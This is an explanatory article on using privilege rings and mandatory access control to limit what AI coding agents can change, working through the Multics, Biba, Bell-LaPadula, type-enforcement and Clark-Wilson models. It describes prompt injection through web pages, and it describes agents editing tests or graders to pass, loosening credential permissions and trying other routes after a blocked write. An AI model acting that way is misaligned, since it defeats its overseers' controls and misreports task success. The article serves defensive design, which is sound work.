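# Privilege rings and mandatory access control for limiting what AI agents can modify

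## What privilege rings and mandatory access control are, and how an AI agent acts

Privilege rings and mandatory access control are two operating-system security methods for limiting what a running program can do. Privilege rings are nested levels of authority. A program in ring 0 has the most authority, and each higher-numbered ring has less. Mandatory access control is a set of access rules that a central authority fixes and that neither the running program nor a file's owner can change. Both methods grew out of the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, where people with different interests ran their programs.

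The same methods apply to AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools, which its outputs trigger. It can edit files, run commands, keep notes between sessions and, in some set-ups, start training another model. Some of the files it can edit may contain its own restrictions, and an agent that can edit its permission settings can, in effect, grant itself any permission those settings control. Privilege rings and mandatory access control can keep the agent from changing such files, whatever the model outputs.

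### How a tool call becomes a changed file

For example, a coding agent might work on a company's repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. The agent reads web pages for documentation, edits the code, keeps a notes file for later sessions, starts sub-agents (further loops that take on part of the task) and can submit a training job for its successor model. A developer tells it to fix a bug in how the program handles dates.

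The model itself only produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, set out the loop as an algorithm. With the operating system's part added, it runs like this for the date bug:

1. The harness builds a list of messages from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the agent's notes and the developer's request, and passes the list to the model.
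2. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool for writing files and gives a path and the new contents.
3. The harness parses the request and runs the tool, which calls on the operating system to open the file for writing.
4. The operating system looks up which user account the process belongs to and whether that account may write to the file. It may, and the contents change.
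5. The harness adds the result to the message list and runs the model again, until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps.

The check in step 4 depends on the account, not on where the request came from, so the operating system cannot distinguish a write the developer wanted from one prompted by a sentence on a web page. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, conclude that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the host user, "in effect at ring 0". The comparison is an overstatement if taken literally, because an ordinary user account lacks the privileges of the operating system's core. Their point is that the agent has no lower privilege level inside it. The standing instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents all enter one model, and everything it outputs carries the same authority.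 Approval prompts and sandboxes (environments in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can reach) narrow that authority at the agent's boundary, but neither adds a second level inside. Sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, so handing one a risky job does not by default reduce what the job can touch.

A user's authority is also often larger than the task suggests. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses "ambient authority" to mean the rights a tool gets from its surroundings, such as access keys stored in environment variables or a connection to internal services. A coding agent needs a command shell to run tests, and any shell command can then read those keys. Goel also describes sandboxed agents that can trigger a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and deploys code. The pipeline runs with production credentials, so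 the agent indirectly has more authority than its own process does. Similarly, an agent can submit a training script that runs on a cluster with access to datasets and model weights.

### Subjects, objects and kinds of access

The vocabulary used here comes largely from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the US Air Force. A subject is a party that can access resources, such as a user or a program. An object is something a subject can access, such as a file or a device. One entity can be both. For example, a sub-agent is a subject when it edits a file and an object when its parent stops it. Reading an object means obtaining its contents, writing means changing them, and executing means running the object as a program. Anderson suggests recording permissions in a matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations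 in the cells.

Agents blur the distinction between reading and executing. When the coding agent reads a web page, the processor doesn't execute the page, but the model may treat a sentence on it as an instruction and follow it. This is called prompt injection, and it means that permission to read carries some risk of unwanted writes elsewhere.

Ten objects matter most to the coding agent.

| Object | Role in the agent's work | Harm from an unwanted access |
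|---|---|---|
| Web page | The agent reads it for documentation | An outsider's text steers later tool calls |
| Source file | The agent reads and edits it | The program gains a bug or a back door |
| Test file | The agent runs it to check the code | A weakened test passes faulty code |
| Notes file | The agent reads it at the start of a session and adds to it | A false note misleads every later session |
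| Permission settings | The harness reads them to decide which tool calls to run | The agent gains access it lacked |
| Deployment credential | The release system uses it to put code into production | Anyone who reads it can release code |
| Audit log | The harness records each tool call in it | Missing entries hide what happened |
| Grader | It scores the successor model's outputs in training | Training rewards the wrong behaviour |
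| Training data | The training job learns from it | The successor learns something else |
| Model checkpoint | It stores the weights of a model | A different model takes its place |

For most of these, the danger is that the agent could modify them. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), treat unauthorized modification as a separate violation from unauthorized release and denial of use, and note that an intruder can change information without ever seeing it. Hiding the grader from the agent therefore does not stop the agent from changing it. The deployment credential is an exception, because reading it is enough to do the damage.

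### Discretionary and mandatory control

Most everyday file permissions are discretionary, meaning that a file's owner, or a program acting for the owner, can change them. Suppose the developer keeps the deployment credential in a file that only her account can read. The coding agent runs a release script, which fails because one step runs under another account and cannot open the file. The agent then issues a command to make the file readable to every account on the machine. The operating system checks that the process belongs to the file's owner and allows the change. The script now works, but every account can read the credential. This violates no access rule, because the owner has the right to loosen the permissions and the agent runs with the owner's rights.

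Security courses teach the same weakness through the Trojan horse, a program with hidden functions. In an example from Saylor Academy's *Mandatory Access Control (MAC) and Discretionary Access Control (DAC)*, an employee adds two hidden operations to a worksheet program and gives it to his manager. When she runs it, the program uses her rights to copy a confidential table into one that he can read. Lecture slides from Purdue University extend the point to software written without malice. An attacker who exploits a bug in such software can make it act with the privileges of whoever started it. The slides present mandatory access control as the answer. An agent that follows an injected instruction is in much the same position as the exploited program, except that the attacker does not need a bug.

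Under mandatory access control, a central policy could forbid agent processes from changing the permissions on the credential. The operating system applies that rule in addition to the owner's settings, so the agent's command fails even though the agent runs as the owner. The developer cannot lift the rule by editing the file's permissions either, so if she has a good reason to share the file, she must ask whoever administers the policy. This inconvenience is a reason to keep discretionary permissions for ordinary files and apply mandatory rules only to the few that matter.

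A mandatory rule must itself be protected from change. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user named O'Hara and a file. To learn whether O'Hara could access the file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the file's access rules, whether he can change who may change those rules, and so on. The same questions apply to the coding agent. Its permission settings may forbid writes to the grader, but the agent may be able to edit those settings, or the startup script that determines which settings file the harness loads. The control is mandatory for the agent only if every such chain ends at something the agent cannot modify. The content of the central policy is a separate choice, for which several formal models exist.

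### Rings, brackets and gates in Multics

The time-sharing system Multics gave rings their classic form. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes processor hardware that supports eight rings for Multics. Rings are defined by nesting. Each ring's access rights are a subset of those of any lower-numbered ring, so anything a program can do in ring 3 it can also do in ring 2, 1 or 0.

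Multics stored programs and data in segments, which for present purposes are files. Each segment carried on/off flags for reading, writing and executing, and three ring numbers, R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3, that fixed how far out each right extended:

- Write bracket: rings 0 to R1 may change the segment.
- Read bracket: rings 0 to R2 may read it.
- Execute bracket: rings R1 to R2 may run it directly.
- Gate extension: rings R2 + 1 to R3 may call it, but only at listed entry points known as gates.

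The execute bracket has a lower limit so that a highly privileged program does not run outer-ring code by accident with its own privileges.

For example, a system might have four rings, 0 to 3, with an untrusted program in ring 3 and an audit log with R1 = 1 and R2 = 3. Every ring can read the log, but only rings 0 and 1 can write to it. To let the program add entries without letting it erase any, the designer supplies a logging procedure with R1 = 1, R2 = 1 and R3 = 3. When the program calls the procedure, the processor checks that ring 3 is in the gate extension and that the call targets a gate, then switches execution to ring 1. The procedure appends the entry and returns, and execution switches back to ring 3. The program cannot jump into the middle of the procedure to skip its checks. If R3 were 2, a call from ring 3 would fail even if it targeted a gate.

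A program can move to a lower-numbered ring only through a gate, but it needs no permission to move to a higher-numbered ring, because it can only lose rights by doing so.

Gates leave one hole, which the designers saw. The logging procedure runs in ring 1, so a ring 3 caller could pass it the address of something that only ring 1 may write, and the procedure would overwrite it on the caller's behalf. Multics closed the hole by checking each reference against the least privileged ring that could have influenced the address. In simplified form:

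effective ring = max(current ring, ring recorded in the pointer, R1 of the segment that held the pointer)

The last term is there because R1 is the outermost ring that could have altered a stored pointer. If a ring 3 program could have written the address, the processor treats the access as coming from ring 3, even while ring 1 code is running. The default harness does nothing like this for an agent, so the file tool treats a path that the model copied from a web page the same as one that the developer typed.

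Rings have limits that also apply to agents. They protect inner rings from outer ones but not the reverse, and they don't protect two programs in the same ring from each other. Rings alone are not mandatory access control, because they enforce a boundary without determining who can change it. In Multics, a segment's ring numbers came from its access control list, the list of users who may access it, and a user program could call the supervisor, the privileged part of the system, to change such a list.

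### The reference monitor and least privilege

Both methods depend on a mechanism that performs the check. Anderson's name for the idea is the reference monitor, and he sets three requirements for any implementation:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a subject can alter the mechanism, its decisions mean nothing.
- It must always run. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
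- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these to the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program within its own memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs needed the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's check suspended. Including the supervisor in the monitor did not help, because the supervisor and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into the system several times.

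Li and colleagues apply the same criteria to rules in an agent's prompt, such as "never edit the test files", and find that such rules meet none of them. Later text in the model's context can override a rule, no separate step checks each tool call against it, and nobody can exhaustively test a large language model. A rule may still make unwanted edits less frequent, but it cannot guarantee that none will happen.

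A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it holds, even one that grants too much access. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege limits what the policy should grant: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". To fix the date bug, the agent needs to write one or two source files and run the tests. It needs no access to the deployment credential or the training data. Rings alone are too coarse to apply this principle well. If the credential and the source files are at the same level and have the same brackets, an agent that can write the source files can also read the credential, so a design usually needs rules for particular objects as well.

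### Where unwanted changes come from

An agent may damage an object by mistake, because someone else's text directed it to, or because the change helps it reach its goal.

An agent's mistakes include misreading a request and using a more powerful tool than the job needs. Goel tested a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, without defences, ten times in each of several scenarios. In one scenario, the agent used the shell in 40% of runs when plain file reading and writing would have been enough. In another, where files in the repository contained injected instructions, it behaved unsafely in 90% of runs. These rates are rough because they come from only ten runs per purpose-built scenario, and other models will differ, but both problems arose without any flaw in the underlying software.

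An agent can also make unwanted changes in pursuit of its goal, even when it understands its instructions and no attacker is involved. If the developer asks the coding agent to make all the tests pass, it can do so by editing the test file, which is often less work than repairing the code. If the agent's task is to produce a successor with a high score, it can improve the successor or change the grader. Goel's threat model excludes this case by assuming that agents are "benign but fallible". Pirch and colleagues instead treat the model as an untrusted actor whose actions the harness must mediate.

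A sound rule blocks a write to the grader whichever of these causes it, but the cause affects how complete the protection has to be. A mistake hits a gap only by chance, so even patchy controls prevent most accidents. Someone who plants instructions on a web page chooses the target, but the attack is limited to the rights the agent holds. An agent pursuing a goal can read the error message from a failed write and try another route, so every remaining gap is more likely to matter. Anderson drew a similar distinction in 1972, observing that commercial systems of the time had controls against accidents and errors but almost none against a legitimate user who set out to defeat them. Li and colleagues find that today's agents are built on a comparable assumption that the model will cooperate, whereas operating systems are designed to allow for the possibility that any program may be hostile.

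## Choosing between rings, secrecy levels, integrity levels and typed domains

We can compare the formal models for an access policy by applying each to the same request. Suppose the coding agent reads a web page about date formats and then edits a source file to fix the date bug. The developer wants the edit, but she does not want a sentence on the page to determine what goes into the file.

In the worked cases below, the web page is in ring 3, the agent and the source file are in ring 2, and the grader and the permission settings are in ring 1. These placements are only for illustration.

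### Secrecy levels: Bell and LaPadula

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed their model between 1973 and 1976 at the MITRE Corporation, which was designing a secure computer for the US Air Force. Every subject and object has a secrecy level with two parts: a classification, such as confidential or secret, and a set of categories, such as the projects the information concerns. Level A is at least as high as level B if A's classification is at least as high and A's categories include all of B's. As Biba (1977) restates them in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, the rules are:

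- No read up: subject s may read object o only if secrecy(o) ≤ secrecy(s).
- No write down: subject s may write object o only if secrecy(s) ≤ secrecy(o).

The second rule, the *-property (or "star property"), guards against Trojan horses. A program that has read a secret cannot copy it into a file that people with lower clearance can read, even if the program's user has permission to write to that file.

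Suppose the web page is public, the source file and the agent are internal, and the deployment credential is secret. The agent may read the page, because public is below internal, and it may edit the source file, because the file and the agent are at the same level. The request succeeds, and neither rule depends on whether the page is reliable. The rules do stop the agent from reading the credential and from posting source code on a public forum.

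Strictly applied, secrecy levels stop an internal agent from fetching a page from a public server. The agent must first send a request, and the address in the request can carry data out. Biba treats a network connection as an object, so sending is a write and receiving is a read. An agent that sends the request is therefore writing to a lower secrecy level, which the rule forbids. The designer must either have a separate public-level process fetch the page or exempt the fetch tool from the rule.

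For limiting what agents can modify, the model's main weakness is that it lets a public-level process of that kind overwrite data at higher levels. Suppose a public-level sub-agent does all the web reading. The source file, the grader and the credential are all at or above its level, so the rule on writing lets it overwrite all of them, even if it cannot read them. This matters because injected text reaches this sub-agent before any other.

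*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) sets tighter rules than the two-line summary and separates writing from appending. A subject may write only to objects at its current level, but it may append to higher ones and read lower ones. Checking a request takes little computation because the system compares it with the subject's current level instead of with every object the subject already has open. Under these rules the public sub-agent cannot replace the grader, but it can append code to it, and one added line may be enough to change the scores.

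A designer could go further and let subjects change only objects at their own level. Secrecy levels then work as a crude integrity policy, but Biba shows that a single level cannot suit information that everyone should read and almost nobody should change. His example is a database of interstate transport routes that many unimportant programs read and emergency logistics depends on. A test file that every subject must be able to read has the same problem. It must have the lowest secrecy level, so any subject at that level can change it, including the sub-agent that reads web pages.

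### Integrity levels: Biba

Biba distinguished two ways to sabotage an object. Direct sabotage is an unauthorised write. In indirect sabotage, which includes prompt injection, the attacker gives bad data or code to a subject that is authorised to write to the object, and that subject does the damage.

His strict integrity policy blocks both by turning the secrecy rules round. An object's integrity level reflects the harm that sabotage of it could do, and a subject's reflects how trustworthy its user is and what its task needs. Because a lower ring number means higher integrity, the rules in ring numbers are:

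- No read down: s may read o only if ring(o) ≤ ring(s).
- No write up: s may write o only if ring(s) ≤ ring(o).
- No call up: s may invoke another subject t only if ring(s) ≤ ring(t).

The third rule is stricter than Multics, which let a program in an outer ring call a program in an inner ring through a gate. Biba also counts executing as reading, because a subject gets its instructions by reading the object that contains them. Treating execution as reading suits language models well, given the risk of prompt injection.

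To carry out the developer's request, one subject must read the page in ring 3 and write the file in ring 2. Its ring number would have to satisfy

3 ≤ ring(s) ≤ 2

and no number does. In ring 2 the agent cannot read the page, and in ring 3 it cannot edit the file.

Splitting the work between subjects does not get round this. Suppose a ring 3 sub-agent reads the page and writes a summary to a notes file, which the main agent then reads. Whenever a subject reads one object and writes another, the rules require ring(object read) ≤ ring(subject) ≤ ring(object written). Along any chain of such steps,

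ring(o₁) ≤ ring(s₁) ≤ ring(o₂) ≤ ring(s₂) ≤ … ≤ ring(oₙ₊₁)

so information can only stay at the same ring number or move to a higher one. Nothing from the page reaches the source file, however many notes files and sub-agents lie between them. The price is that the agent has to fix the bug without the page. The team could keep a vetted copy of the documentation in ring 2, but somebody has to do the vetting.

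Folders need the same protection as the files in them. If the agent can rename the folder that holds the grader and put another folder in its place, the next training job loads the wrong grader, even though nobody wrote to the original. Biba therefore requires a folder's integrity level to be at least as high as that of everything in it. With rings, a folder's ring number must be no higher than that of any file in it.

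Biba recommended strict integrity over the other policies he compared. He thought it gave the greatest practicable protection, and that a simple rule applied everywhere would be the easiest to verify. He accepted that some users would find it too cumbersome. According to Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, "the Biba model" now usually means strict integrity.

### The low-water mark: lowering the agent instead of refusing the read

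Biba's low-water-mark policy allows any read but moves the subject afterwards:

new ring(s) = max(ring(s), ring(o))

The rules on writing and calling stay as they were. The request then runs as follows:

1. The agent starts in ring 2 and reads the source file. max(2, 2) = 2, so it stays in ring 2.
2. It reads the web page. max(2, 3) = 3, so it drops to ring 3.
3. It asks to write to the source file. The rule requires ring(s) ≤ ring(o), but 3 is greater than 2, and the system refuses.
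4. It can still write to ring 3 objects, such as a scratch file that holds a proposed fix.

If the agent edits the file before reading the page, both steps succeed, because the page cannot have influenced the edit. Multics similarly took the maximum over the rings that could have influenced an address. The low-water mark extends this idea from addresses to everything the subject reads.

The policy gives the same guarantee about chains as strict integrity, and it lets the agent work in ring 2 until it reads something untrusted. But a single read can lock the agent out of the files it needs. Biba called this behaviour "rather disagreeable" and saw no way to recover except by restarting the subject. For a language model, restarting has to mean a new session whose context contains nothing derived from the page. If the harness resets the ring number but leaves the page's text in the context, the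 model can still follow an instruction in that text, now with ring 2 rights.

Biba also considered lowering the object as well as the subject. The subject drops after a read as before, but the system allows every write and then sets new ring(o) = max(ring(s), ring(o)). The agent's edit would move the source file to ring 3. This doesn't prevent corruption, and a few careless reads eventually lower every file to the least trusted level. The same calculation is more useful as a record. The system can keep a separate corruption level for each file without changing access, so a reviewer can see that an agent edited the date code after reading ring 3 text. As Biba pointed out, the reviewer can see the damage only after it has happened.

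### Why plain rings let the page through

Biba's ring policy keeps the rules on writing and calling but drops the rule on reading, so it stops direct sabotage but not indirect sabotage through what the agent reads. The agent reads the page, stays in ring 2 and edits the source file. If the page contains an instruction to add a back door and the model follows it, the policy still allows the edit, because the check compares only the agent's ring with the file's.

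Under this policy, the program that reads untrusted data is responsible for checking it. The slides from Purdue University describe the underlying assumption that subjects "can correctly process inputs" and produce data of a certain integrity. That assumption is reasonable for a small parser that accepts only dates, because someone can read its code and test it, but not for a language model that reads free text and is open to prompt injection.

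Plain rings still protect objects in rings more privileged than the agent's. A ring 2 agent cannot write to the grader in ring 1, whatever instructions the page contains. The damage stays in rings 2 and 3 until a more privileged subject reads something there. If a supervising agent in ring 1 reads the ring 2 notes file, injected text can pass from the page through the notes to the supervisor, which is allowed to change the grader. Plain rings are therefore enough to protect ring 1 objects only if every subject in rings 0 and 1 validates what it reads. A designer should keep language models out of those rings or apply the rule on reading to any that run there.

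No assignment of levels prevents the agent from making mistakes within its own authority. If the agent misunderstands the bug report and breaks the date code, every version of Biba's rules allows the write, as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted. Biba conceded that a mandatory policy has little effect on accidental errors by a program with enough privilege.

### Combining secrecy and integrity: Denning's lattice

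Integrity rules do not protect secrets. If the deployment credential is in ring 1, strict integrity lets a ring 3 agent read it, because 1 ≤ 3. A system that holds both secrets and critical files needs secrecy rules as well as integrity rules.

A system that enforces both secrecy and integrity needs a separate label for each. With a single label, the secrecy rules let a subject read objects at or below its level, while strict integrity lets it read only those at or above. The subject can then read only objects at its own level, so, as Ray (2018) notes in lecture slides, no information flows between classes. Separate labels avoid this and describe real files better, since a customer's crash report can be confidential but untrustworthy, while a published coding standard is public and trustworthy.

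Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), gave such policies a common mathematical form. It has a set of security classes, a relation A → B meaning that information may flow from class A to class B, and an operation A ⊕ B that gives the class of information derived from both. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, lists Denning's axioms:

1. The set of classes is finite.
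2. The relation → is a partial order. Every class can flow to itself, two different classes cannot flow to each other, and if A → B and B → C, then A → C.
3. There is a lowest class, from which information can flow to every other.
4. A ⊕ B is the least upper bound of A and B, the lowest class to which both can flow.

Sandhu considers the justification for axioms 1 and 2 stronger than that for 3 and 4.

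For the coding agent, let a class be a pair (secrecy, ring), with public = 0, internal = 1 and secret = 2. Information may flow from one pair to another if neither number falls. The web page is (0, 3) and the source file is (1, 2). An agent that has read both has a context of class

(0, 3) ⊕ (1, 2) = (max(0, 1), max(3, 2)) = (1, 3)

The agent may write only to objects with secrecy of at least 1 and a ring number of at least 3, such as an internal scratch file. It may not write to the source file, because the page might have influenced its output, or to a public web form, because its output might contain source code. Both refusals are correct if the aim is to block every possible flow, but together they leave the agent able to do little useful work.

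### Two sub-agents that distrust each other

Suppose sub-agent A works on the date code and sub-agent B on the payment code. Each reads different outside material, and the developer wants to prevent each from corrupting the other's files. Ring numbers cannot express this restriction. If one sub-agent has a lower ring number, it can write to files in the other's ring, and if the numbers are equal, both can. Biba observed the same limit in the Multics rings.

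A partial order works better because it allows classes that are not comparable. Biba's integrity levels include compartments, which work like the categories in secrecy levels. If A is in one compartment and B is in another, neither can read or write the other's files.

That is too much separation if the sub-agents have to cooperate. The developer might want B to receive A's results only after a checking program has inspected them. No partial order can express this, because if A's information may flow to the checker and the checker's information may flow to B, then by Denning's second axiom A's information may also flow directly to B.

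*Security Anti-Pattern* (2008), an article on a security blog, describes the same difficulty in a system that passed data between two coalition partners. Neither partner ranked above the other, so the article concludes that the Bell-LaPadula policy has no meaning there. This is slightly overstated, since categories can keep the partners apart, but they cannot describe an exchange that has to pass through a filter. The usual solution is to exempt the filter from the policy. The article objects, when discussing a related system, that this makes the policy irrelevant.

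Bell allowed such exemptions only if someone first demonstrated that the exempt subject would not leak information. That might be possible for a small filter, but nobody can currently do it for a language model.

Authority among agents need not be linear either. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that delegation can branch and merge, for example when one sub-agent takes work from two parents. They recommend keeping one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where content came from and where it can go. The system consults both at each tool call, because an agent may have enough authority for an action prompted by text that should not be allowed to trigger it. In the running example, the delegation graph records the agent's right to edit the source file, and the provenance graph records the web page's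 influence on the edit. A fixed ring number covers only the agent's right to edit.

### Typed domains: type enforcement and SELinux

Type enforcement uses a table instead of levels. An administrator assigns each subject to a domain and each object to a type, and the table lists what each domain may do to each type. Earl Boebert and Dick Kain proposed it in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies*. The US National Security Agency later built it into its security-enhanced version of Linux, according to Linux Journal's *Some Thoughts on the Occasion of the NSA Linux Release*. That work became SELinux, a mandatory access control system for Linux that bases its access decisions mainly on type enforcement.

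A table for the date bug might split the work between two agents and an ordinary checking program. An empty cell means no access.

| Domain | Web page | Raw extract | Checked extract | Source file | Test file | Deployment credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader agent | read | write | | | | |
| Checker | | read | write | | | |
| Editor agent | | | read | read, write | read | |
| Release program | | | | read | | read |

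The reader agent opens the web page and writes what it finds to the raw extract. The checker inspects the extract and copies acceptable parts to a second file. The editor agent reads that file and edits the source. The original request, in which one agent reads the page and then edits the source file, fails because no row in the table allows both. The work can still get done, but the page's content can reach the source file only through the checker. The table can allow each step without allowing the direct route because each cell is set independently, whereas a partial order that allowed each step would also allow the direct route.

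Security engineers call this arrangement an assured pipeline. *Security Anti-Pattern* gives the example of an incoming process that can write to a virus scanner but not read from it, while the scanner can write to the outgoing process. Hoffman, Greve and Smith, in *Using Type Enforcement to Assure a Configurable Pipeline*, applied the method to an email guard. The administrator chose the filters and their order, and type enforcement ensured that every message went through them in that order.

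The protection is only as good as the checker. If the checker copies free text, injected sentences get through too. A checker that accepts only short strings in a date format leaves an attacker very little room to inject instructions, but it also discards most of the documentation the agent needed. The checker's program file also needs a type that neither agent has permission to write to.

A table can also describe the two sub-agents that distrust each other. Each may write its own files and may read the other's work only from a file that the checker writes. But a table with twenty domains and fifty types has a thousand cells, and one wrong entry can open a path around the checker. Biba's argument about chains covers every possible assignment of levels, whereas somebody must trace the paths in each particular table and retrace them after every change. In *Practical Domain and Type Enforcement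 for UNIX*, Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995) judged type enforcement flexible and strong but held back by the work of administering it, and they proposed an enhanced version to make it simpler and more compatible with existing systems.

### Certified procedures: Clark and Wilson

The checker in the pipeline is a program that people have decided to trust, but type enforcement does not specify what would justify that trust. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this in 1987 with a model based on commercial practice, where fraud and error are a greater concern than espionage. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) includes a summary of the model's rules by Donn Parker and Peter Neumann.

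The model divides data into constrained items, which the system must keep valid, and unconstrained items, which nobody vouches for. The system enforces four rules:

- Users change constrained items only through approved procedures, never directly.
- A user may run a procedure only with explicit authorisation. Each authorisation is a triple that names a user, a program and the data the program may touch.
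- The system authenticates every user.
- Only a security officer may change the authorisations.

People then have to certify what the system cannot check. A verification procedure must confirm that constrained items are valid to begin with, and every approved procedure must keep valid data valid. Each operation must leave a log entry, and a procedure that receives unconstrained data must validate or reject it. Finally, the allocation of triples must separate duties. In purchasing, for example, different people request the goods, issue the order, receive the delivery and authorise the payment, so that no one can commit fraud alone.

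Applied to the running example, the source file is a constrained item and the web page is not:

1. The agent reads the page and drafts an edit. The draft is unconstrained data.
2. The agent submits the draft to a patch procedure. The system checks that the triple (coding agent, patch procedure, date module) is on the list. There is no triple for the test file, so a draft that changes the tests fails at this step.
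3. The procedure checks that the program still compiles and passes its tests. If it does not, the procedure rejects the whole draft.
4. A reviewer who did not write the draft approves it, and the procedure applies the change and logs it.

The request succeeds without the agent writing to the file. The agent must act as the user rather than as the approved procedure, because someone has to certify that the procedure always keeps valid files valid, and nobody can certify that for a language model.

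The difficulty then lies in certification. Parker and Neumann note that the model is designed to have as few certification rules as possible because they are much harder to satisfy than enforcement rules. It is unclear what "valid" should mean for source code, since a program can compile, pass every test and still contain a back door. Certification is more plausible where the permitted changes are few and simple, as in a procedure that sets a training job's learning rate within a fixed range. Separation of duty is also weaker if the reviewer is another copy of the same AI model reading the same web page, since one injected instruction could mislead both.

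Certified procedures can be used alongside levels. The workshop's participants came to see Clark and Wilson's model as broadly compatible with the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted systems, which relied on levels. The criteria dealt mainly with the operating system, and the model's rules with the application running on it. An agent system can be layered in the same way, with rings protecting the patch procedure's code and triples controlling who may use it.

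### Matching the model to the part of the system

Some recent designs for agents use labels and paths instead of a single order. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe SEAgent, a mandatory access control system that labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes. SEAgent records how information moves between them and checks the resulting paths against a policy to decide whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. A policy for the coding agent could require approval for any path from a web tool to a file-writing tool.

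No attack succeeded against SEAgent in tests on two standard collections of attacks on agents, and it did about as well on ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. In the same study, IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates tools from one another, lost up to 34% in task success. But Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that an agent exceeds its privileges only when hostile input prompts it to. The tests therefore provide little evidence about an agent that edits the grader to raise its score. A rule that denies every agent process write access to the grader does not depend on why an agent tries to edit it.

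Biba's rule on writing is a sensible starting point for the coding agent because it protects the grader and the permission settings whatever the model outputs. The rule on reading matters most for agents with more privilege than the coding agent. Secrecy levels are worth adding for the credential and outgoing traffic. Tables and certified procedures take more work to set up and maintain, so they belong at the few points where untrusted material has to influence something important. All of these models depend on a reference monitor that the agent cannot bypass or alter.

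| Model | Agent reads the page, then edits the file | Part of an agent system it suits | Assumption about labels | Assumption about subjects | Code that people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy levels (Bell-LaPadula) | Allows both, if another process fetches the page | Credentials, private data, outgoing traffic | Someone has rated each object's secrecy correctly | May try to leak what they read | Any subject exempt from the rule on writing |
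| Strict integrity (Biba) | Refuses the read | Supervising agents, graders, permission settings | Ratings of trustworthiness are correct and fixed | Anything less trusted that they read may corrupt them | Whatever vets outside data for use in a lower-numbered ring |
| Low-water mark (Biba) | Allows the read, then refuses the edit | Sessions that do trusted work before they browse | Starting ratings are correct and each read updates the subject's | Reading may corrupt them, but a clean restart cures it | The code that tracks reads and clears the context |
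| Plain rings | Allows both | Ordinary programs that guard inner-ring objects from agents | Ratings are correct and fixed | Validate everything they read | Every program in the inner rings |
| Type enforcement | Refuses one agent both steps, but allows a route through a checker | Tool processes, pipelines, sub-agents that distrust each other | Every cell in the table is correct | May do anything their row allows | The checkers |
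| Certified procedures (Clark-Wilson) | Allows the read, and the edit only through the patch procedure | Code releases, changes to training settings | The list of triples is correct and separates duties | May submit bad input but do not collude | Every approved procedure and verification procedure |

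## Assigning a ring to everything the agent can change

The ring an object needs depends more on what someone could do by editing it than on what it contains. Suppose the company's build server runs the tests and also holds the deployment credential. Anyone who can edit the test file for the date bug can add a line that reads the credential, and the build server will run it. The test file therefore needs the same protection as the credential, even though it is a few lines long and never reaches a customer, which would otherwise make ring 3 reasonable.

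The general rule is that whatever controls an object must be at least as trustworthy as the object. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy*, guidance for system administrators, calls this the clean source principle. An object's ring number must therefore be no higher than that of anything it can influence.

One system can influence another through a chain of intermediate systems, which makes the influence easy to miss. *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025), an article from the security company SpecterOps, gives the example of a private GitHub repository. Staff log in to GitHub through Entra, Microsoft's cloud identity service, and Entra copies its accounts from Active Directory, a directory on the company's own servers. An attacker who takes over an Active Directory account may therefore reach the repository, even if the repository's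 administrator has never thought about Active Directory.

### The influence graph

A short algorithm follows these chains:

1. List every object the agent might change and every program that uses one of them.
2. Give each object a starting ring according to the harm a change would do if nothing else used it. Give each program the ring of the most privileged object it writes or credential it holds.
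3. Draw an edge from object o to p if p executes, loads or trusts o. Here "trusts" means that p acts on o's contents without checking them.
4. For each edge, set ring(o) = min(ring(o), ring(p)).
5. Repeat step 4 until a full pass changes nothing.

Repeating the pass matters when files form a chain of dependencies. Suppose the test file imports a helper file, and both start in ring 3. If the first pass handles the helper first, the helper stays in ring 3 because the test file is still there. The test file then drops to ring 1, the build server's ring, and the second pass moves the helper to ring 1 too.

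The algorithm always stops, because ring numbers only fall and cannot go below 0. With n objects and programs in four rings, there can be at most 3n reductions. The order of the edges does not affect the result:

final ring(o) = the lowest starting ring among o and everything reachable from o along the edges

Microsoft notes that control relationships in real organisations often form loops. The algorithm gives everything in a loop the same ring.

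The graph leaves out writes because Biba's rule on writing, ring(subject) ≤ ring(object), decides them once the rings are final. The result also satisfies his rule on reading wherever there is an edge, since no program depends on anything with a higher ring number than its own. When a program reads something with a higher ring number, the low-water mark instead moves the program outward. *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) describes a design that partly follows the low-water mark. It does not lower the level of a data or configuration file after a suspect process writes to it, on the grounds that a separate rule keeps such processes away from the important files. That rule still requires someone to know which files are important, and the influence graph is one way to identify them.

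### The ten objects

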